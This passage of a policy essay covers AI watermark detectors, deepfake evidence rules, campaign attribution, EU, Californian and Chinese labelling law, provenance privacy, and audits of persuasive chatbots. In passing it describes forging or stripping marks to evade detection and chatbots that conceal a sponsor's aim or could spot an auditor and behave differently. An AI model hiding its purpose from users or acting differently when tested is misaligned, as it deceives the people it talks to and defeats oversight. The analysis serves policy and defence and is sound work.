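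The number of deepfakes judges have noticed is a weak reason to wait, since the good ones go unnoticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested on a fabricated recording from an informant. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has shown that AI made the recording, so Rule 901(c) might not have covered it. The defence would also have needed evidence of fabrication, and a detector for AI watermarks may have found nothing.

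Rulemaking has since slowed further. The committee planned to hear from technologists and lawyers at a symposium in the autumn. LCJ, an advocacy group, proposed in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the symposium ask whether the drafts are needed at all. The committee scheduled its meeting for 15 October in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI evidence. In Ontario, by contrast, a committee had draft rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected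 to release the text in November, Wilbur (2026) reported early that month in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

A second American draft, Rule 707, would affect detectors because it covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, for example when a paralegal uploads a photograph to a checking tool and prints the answer. Under the committee's May revision, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the tool reliably produces its results. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee that supervises all the federal rules decided in June to send the draft back for more study.

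Whether or not the rule passes, the committee's questions are a good test of a detector. Has anyone independent of its maker evaluated it? Can the other side get access to it? Does the other side know how and why it works? Watermark detectors do badly on this test because their makers keep keys and some details secret to stop forgers. That secrecy makes a watermark weaker evidence in a trial, though a court could reduce the problem by letting an expert for each side test the detector under a confidentiality order. A C2PA check does better because both sides can run it with published software and should get the same answer.

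### Who is behind a campaign

Knowing that AI made a video doesn't tell an investigator who made it or for whom. LB.ua's *Росія запустила новий фейк для залякування жителів Сум* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation exposed a TikTok deepfake in which a supposed resident of Sumy complained that the city had no water and that the authorities refused to make repairs. The same month, *AI造假戰爭影片逼真 俄羅斯藉此動搖烏克蘭士氣* (2026), from Taiwan's national news agency CNA, described increasingly realistic videos that make Ukrainian troops seem demoralised, and attributed them to Russia. A watermark in any of these videos could identify the AI generator, but people in Moscow, Kyiv and Taipei may all use the same generator.

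Investigators usually attribute a campaign by connecting accounts, for example because they post the same text within the same minute or share a phone number or web server. A shared watermark from a popular generator adds little evidence. Suppose analysts think there is an even chance that two networks have the same operator, and both post videos from a generator that 30% of such operators use. Even if every operator uses a single tool, the match raises the chance only to about 77%. A shared certificate or a signed record that names the same source file would be far stronger evidence, because two unrelated operators would almost never have either in common.

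Signed dates can also show that a forger prepared a video in advance, for example if the record for a video of "this morning's explosion" shows that somebody generated it the day before. Careful operators will strip such a record, so investigators will mostly catch careless ones this way. An operator could also use Young and colleagues' "reversal" attacks to add marks from a rival country's AI tool and mislead investigators.

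Marks may be most useful for identifying which company an investigator should ask. The company can then search its records for the account that made the file. A watermark like Claude's contains nothing about the user, so it can't identify the account by itself. Company records have already supported public attributions, and these are the strongest kind of documented case. In May 2024 OpenAI described five influence operations that had used its models, including the Russian campaign Doppelganger and the Chinese campaign Spamouflage. Its evidence came from account activity on its own service and from networks, not from watermarks in the posts, and it linked the accounts to campaigns that other researchers were already tracking.

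### Missing tools and late answers

Forgers can avoid marks by using openly available models, so an examiner will more often catch people who used a mainstream tool and didn't try to hide it. Many of them are worth catching, such as a fraudster who sends an insurer a generated photograph of a damaged car.

Examiners also depend on the companies that run the detectors. A company can restrict access, as Anthropic does, or change its watermark and stop supporting the old one. A trial may take place five years after the recording, so an investigator who gets a positive result should save the exact file, the date, the version of the tool and the full output. Some evidence, such as footage of a child victim, shouldn't go to an outside company. A company may also have a stake in whether its own product is found to have made something harmful.

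Delay matters more for some examiners than for others. A prosecutor can spend a month on the bystander's video without losing anything by the delay. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio recording spread in which party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation, but the recording had appeared during the legal silence period before the vote, when the media were supposed to avoid election coverage. A detector that produced a result within minutes would have helped the fact-checkers, though they would still have had to reach people who had already heard the recording.

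## What disclosure laws require and whom they serve

A detector could have helped the Slovak fact-checkers only if the tool that made the recording had marked its output. EU law now requires that marking. The same article of the law contains other duties, which fall on different people and serve different users, and several would still be useful even if no reader ever looked at a notice.

### What Article 50 asks of whom

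The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses one professionally, as an advertising agency might. Article 50 requires providers to inform users that they are interacting with AI and to mark output, and it requires deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-written text.

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July the Commission approved their content but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to its covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations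 for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists them as adopted and provides them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

A chatbot's provider can usually meet the duty to inform with one prominent notice before the conversation starts. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions, financial advice and other risky uses. Providers don't need a notice where it's obvious that the user is talking to an AI, but the Commission wants "almost no doubt left" and rules out this exception for chatbots that children or confused elderly people may use.

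Requiring disclosure could still help many people, even though 98 to 99% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised a chatbot without any label. A 1% error rate among 50 million users would mean half a million people mistaking a chatbot for a human. The participants were also adults who had signed up for online studies, so the public probably makes the mistake more often.

The marking duty covers synthetic audio, images, video and text, but not source code, spelling corrections or translations. Claude's watermark also appears in translations, so it goes further than the guidelines require. Providers must also supply a way to detect the marks, because an undetectable mark does not meet the duty. Together, the marks and detectors must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. Reliable means they work under normal conditions, and robust means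 they also withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks.

Article 50 requires that people receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. This is hard to apply to an invisible mark, and the Commission interprets "first exposure" here as the moment when somebody opens the detector to check a file. On this reading, the mark serves people who choose to check. The Commission lists them as regulators, researchers, journalists, civil society groups, platforms, copyright holders and any member of the public who may come across the content. Anthropic's decision to limit its detector to approved organisations fits poorly with the inclusion of the public.

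*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. On 2 December the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which lawmakers evidently thought no label could make acceptable. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for a missing mark.

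The duty to label deepfakes covers AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that plausibly could exist, and the maker need not intend to deceive. A synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating staff counts, as does an advertisement in which AI has made the product look better than it is, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Viewers must be able to perceive the label without any tool. Evidently artistic or satirical works can carry a more discreet notice.

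AI-written text needs a label only if somebody publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, it is exempt if a competent person has reviewed and fact-checked it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. The Commission wants the responsible person's or publisher's name and contact details to be easy to find. If AI rewrites a paragraph after an editor approves the article, the exemption no longer applies.

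A voluntary code of practice turns these requirements into technical measures. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the code generally requires several layers of marking, whereas the guidelines would allow a single technique that met all four standards. Companies that sign the code can prove compliance by following it. Others must explain how their own measures compare, and can expect more questions from regulators.

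National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms the lower figure is the limit. A company with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million, and a studio with a turnover of €4 million risks up to €120,000.

### Platforms and political advertisers

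A platform that only distributes other people's AI content is not a deployer, and the European Commission encourages it to preserve the marks on that content. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent labels on deceptive generated or manipulated media among the measures they may take.

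*Drowning in AI Slop* explains that labeling deepfakes is one option on a list of measures platforms can take. But the Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend labels that stay on a post when people share it again, and Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have signed a code of conduct on disinformation that commits them to detect prohibited AI manipulation and warn users about it. Still, platforms need only take measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, so a platform that labels a third of its deepfakes isn't automatically breaking the law.

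The DSA measure has one clear advantage over the AI Act in that it doesn't depend on the technology. It applies to video-game footage passed off as real war footage, which no AI rule can cover, and to fakes whose makers have no duty to label them. A genuine photograph with a false caption seems to escape both laws, because the picture is neither generated nor manipulated.

Political advertising has its own regulation, (EU) 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise its main requirements: political advertisements must be labelled as such, name their sponsor and, if they were targeted using personal data, explain the main targeting criteria. Of these laws, only this one is mainly about who wants to influence the reader, and it applies whether or not an advertisement was made with AI. Even if every voter ignores the sponsor's name, a journalist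 can use it to trace the campaign.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, amended in 2025, took effect on the same day as Article 50 of the EU AI Act, eleven months after China's labelling rules. The three systems assign the burden of disclosure differently.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | August 2026; marks in older systems, December 2026 | August 2026 | September 2025 |
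| Content that providers must mark | Audio, images, video, text | Audio, images, video | Audio, images, video, text, virtual scenes |
| Visible labels | Professional deployers, on deepfakes and unreviewed text | Providers must offer users the option | Providers in many cases; people who post must declare AI content |
| Platforms | The largest must reduce risks, and labels are one listed measure | Large ones must read, display and keep provenance data from 2027 | Must check files for marks and label posts |
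| Cameras and phones | No duty | New devices must offer signed records from 2028 | No duty |

California's law requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden record in each file with the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. They must also give the public a free detection tool. From 2027, a large platform must tell users when such data is available and may not knowingly strip it. This rule directly addresses the loss of marks at upload, which the EU only encourages platforms to prevent. The law does not cover text, where marks are least reliable.

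Chinese platforms must label posts according to how certain they are that the content is AI-generated. If the file's metadata indicates AI, the platform labels the post as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares AI, the label says the content may be AI-generated, and if the platform only finds traces of AI, the label says it is suspected. This is more honest than using a single label. But the "suspected" category makes it easier for platforms to label human work by mistake, and few creators whose work is mislabeled will care that the wording was cautious.

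Providers in China may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility. They must then log who asked and keep that record for at least six months. An investigator can use the record whether or not anybody read a label, and a government can also use it to find a satirist.

### What remains when readers ignore the notice

| Duty | Who must act | Main users | What remains if readers ignore it |
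|---|---|---|---|
| Say that a chatbot is an AI | Provider | The person in the conversation | Respect for the right to know; liability |
| Mark output and supply a detector | Provider | Platforms, investigators, researchers | Almost everything |
| Label deepfakes | Professional deployer | Viewers | Liability |
| Label unreviewed text | Professional deployer | Readers | Liability; a reason to have an editor check it |
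| Reduce systemic risks (DSA) | Very large platforms | Viewers, regulators | Duties to regulators; other measures such as demotion |
| Name political sponsors | Sponsors and publishers | Voters, journalists, rivals | A record of who paid |

Marking hardly depends on readers, so experiments on labels give no reason to repeal the requirement to mark. Arguments against the requirement have to be based on marks being lost or forged.

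A fraud case usually requires proof that someone was deceived and lost something as a result. Under a disclosure law, a regulator who finds an unlabelled deepfake in an advertisement only has to show that the company made it with AI and that it could pass as authentic, even if a label would have changed few minds. The duty to label also gives an honest employee something to point to when a manager wants the label removed. These laws don't work against anonymous accounts in other countries.

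The chatbot notice is the hardest requirement to defend by its effects, because nobody has shown that it changes what people believe. The best argument for it is that people have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not this leads to the better decisions the European Commission hopes for.

Suppose a woman spends a month confiding in someone she takes for a volunteer on a support line, then learns that it was a chatbot. The advice may have been good, and she might have taken it even if she had known its source. She still has a complaint, because she confided in a person who didn't exist. Most people would want to choose whether to confide in a machine, even if they would have said yes.

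Experiments on persuasion can't measure whether a disclosure leads people to avoid a chatbot altogether. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to complete two rounds of conversation, and they acknowledge this limit of their design. If a notice made a tenth of people close the chat window, it would have served each of them, but the average change of opinion among those who stayed might be the same as without the notice.

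A right to know can't cover every fact about how something was made, such as which word processor a novelist used. The right seems strongest where people would assume no AI was involved and would care if it was. That fits a voice on the telephone or a news photograph better than the background of a car advertisement. Article 50 draws roughly this line by exempting obvious AI, standard editing and reviewed text.

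It also matters which fact people have a right to know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite philosophical work arguing that hidden influence is objectionable because the influencer conceals a purpose. If that is right, and the chatbot on the support line had instructions to sell the woman insurance, telling her only that it was an AI would leave out the most objectionable fact. The right-to-know argument therefore supports the present law, but it more strongly supports a rule requiring disclosure of aims.

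### Who falls outside the rules

Forgers can avoid marks by using openly available models, and the law does little to stop them. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but the European Commission says it does not cover a model on its own. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home can usually remove any marking code that came with them without regulators finding out.

The duty still covers mainstream tools, so investigators can catch careless forgers who use them. Starting in 2027, California will try to narrow the gap by barring websites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering any that don't mark their output. That should make such systems harder to find, but a determined user needs only one copy from elsewhere.

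The EU deliberately left a larger gap for private individuals. A person who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media has no duty to label it, according to the European Commission's official Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. By contrast, the consultation draft of May 2026 reportedly excluded publicly posted deepfakes from the personal exemption.

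The duty to label now depends on whether the person posting gets regular economic benefit or has some other professional role. A retired teacher who posts a fake video of the mayor taking a bribe has no labelling duty, even if a million people watch it, while a creator who regularly earns advertising money risks a fine for posting the same clip without a label. A rule about deception would more sensibly depend on the size of the audience. The Commission had a reason to protect people who make joke videos for their families, but a limit on audience size could have done that too. For now, the provider's mark and the platform's own rules have to cover the retired teacher's video. China avoids this gap by requiring everyone who posts AI content to declare it, but that also regulates ordinary people's jokes.

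### Stigma

Labels can also do harm when AI use is innocent. The experiments on headlines and Instagram profiles found that labels somewhat reduced trust in honest content and engagement with it. A legal duty to label would extend this loss to people who deceive nobody.

Article 50's exceptions remove much of the problem. Someone who uses a synthetic voice because of a disability doesn't trigger the marking duty when the technology only conveys their own words. Newspapers can publish AI-drafted text without a label if an editor checks the facts. The exception for edited text also makes the label more informative. The participants who distrusted "AI-generated" headlines assumed that no human had supervised them. If publishers labelled only the public-interest texts that the law covers, that assumption would be correct and readers would have good reason to be more careful.

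Labels on images and video don't improve in the same way, because human review doesn't remove the duty to label deepfakes. A charity that uses a realistic generated picture to protect a real victim's identity must label it, just as a company must label a misleading deepfake advertisement. The exceptions also favour organisations with staff, such as a newspaper with an editor who can take responsibility. A blogger who uses AI to write about health policy must be competent to review the text herself or find somebody who is. Cautious companies may also label everything, which would make the label less informative and teach people to ignore it. The Commission warns of "banner blindness".

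### Marks that could expose a source

WITNESS, a human-rights group that trains people to film abuses, and Techdirt, a technology policy blog, have warned that provenance marks may expose journalists and their sources. Exposure is a more serious harm than stigma because it could lead to arrest.

A provenance record can identify someone without containing a name. Suppose a thousand people attended a banned demonstration and one of them sent a newspaper a signed photograph. If the record gives the phone's model and 2% of the crowd carried that model, the police have 20 suspects. If the phone signs every picture with the same certificate, the police could identify the owner from a single holiday photograph on a public account. Identifiers in AI-generated content can also expose people. The public may be unable to trace the identifier in an anonymous cartoon, but a company that stores it with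 the user's account details can name the artist when a court asks.

Making marks optional gives only partial protection. Once most genuine pictures carry a record, editors and platforms may treat the others as suspect, so a witness who leaves the record off for safety may not be believed.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, marks under Article 50 should concern how content was made, not who made it. Providers should therefore not process information about the creator for marking or detection, and they must delete any other personal data once detection is finished. California also separates data about the system from data about the person, and it bars its public detection tools from revealing personal data. These rules limit what a mark reveals, but they don't stop a company from keeping ordinary account records for other reasons.

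Technical designs can do more to protect anonymity. C2PA allows anonymous and pseudonymous records, and it lets a later editor redact some statements from earlier records. Google's Pixel 10 phones use each signing key for a single photograph, so two pictures from one phone don't share a certificate. This protection depends on whether the authority that issues the certificates keeps a record of which phone received each one. If it does, a court can order it to identify the phone that took a picture. If it doesn't, nobody can revoke one dishonest user's certificates without affecting others.

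To protect a source, an editor can also check the original with its full provenance record, store it securely, and publish a copy without the source's data under the newspaper's own signature. Readers then have to trust the newspaper instead of the camera, as they always have when a source is anonymous. This protection fails if police seize the original, so for the most dangerous material the editor may have to destroy the record after checking it and lose some of the evidence.

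### Making chatbots state their purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the law to require the kind of intent disclosure that halved the chatbot's influence in their experiment. They look to the political advertising regulation as a model, and want the disclosures to be binding and auditable.

The EU's guidelines already say that AI agents that deal with people, for example to negotiate a contract, should disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting" as well as their artificial nature. That would reveal a campaign's sponsor, but not its aim or methods. The guidelines also go further than Article 50 of the AI Act itself, which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, so a company that objected might well win in court.

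A binding rule would have to define which chatbots are persuasive. A campaign's chatbot that argues for a rent cap clearly is. A shop's assistant recommends the shop's own products, but customers know that without a notice. A health service's chatbot that encourages vaccination is harder to classify. Disclosure made the British participants judge the campaign more harshly, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worry that governments with good reasons to persuade would be judged more harshly too. That may be fair, because a health service shouldn't have to hide its purpose to persuade people. But if honest institutions disclose and dishonest ones don't, the rule weakens the more truthful side of a debate.

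A company could publish a chatbot's instructions in full without telling users why the chatbot argues as it does. It could train the model on thousands of one-sided conversations and then instruct it only to "answer helpfully", or it could connect the chatbot to a library that contains only studies on one side of the question.

An audit would therefore have to examine behaviour as well as documents. The operator could file its full instructions, training aims and sources with a regulator, and attach a hash of the instructions to every conversation. Users couldn't read the instructions from the hash, which would protect trade secrets, but an auditor could check that it matched the filed version. If an operator used different instructions in 5% of its conversations, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those conversations about 95% of the time. The sample is useful only if the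 operator hasn't falsified the logs. If each user received a copy of their own conversation with its hash, the auditor could compare users' copies with the operator's logs.

Test conversations would catch bias that doesn't appear in the chatbot's instructions. An auditor could pose as an undecided citizen 100 times and record which side the chatbot favoured. If it were equally likely to favour either side, the count for each would average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so a count of 70 would be four standard deviations above the average. That result would give the auditor a reason to compare the chatbot's behaviour with its operator's declared purpose, but it wouldn't prove a hidden agenda, because an honest chatbot should favour one side on some questions. For the test to work, the chatbot must be unable to recognise the auditor.

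Google and Meta stopped running political advertisements in the EU before the main political advertising rules applied, and both complained of legal uncertainty. A heavy disclosure duty might similarly drive legitimate campaigns away from chatbots and leave chatbots to operators who ignore the law.

A narrow rule would avoid much of this. It could begin with chatbots that someone pays to deploy on elections and legislation, require one sentence naming the sponsor and the position the chatbot argues for, and reserve the full instructions for auditors. That sentence might not work as well as the full disclosure, because it would leave out any orders to hide the chatbot's aim, but Orchinik and Rand's general warning suggests that a short notice could be enough. A general warning needs no audit, but it doesn't let users tell a campaign's chatbot from a neutral one.
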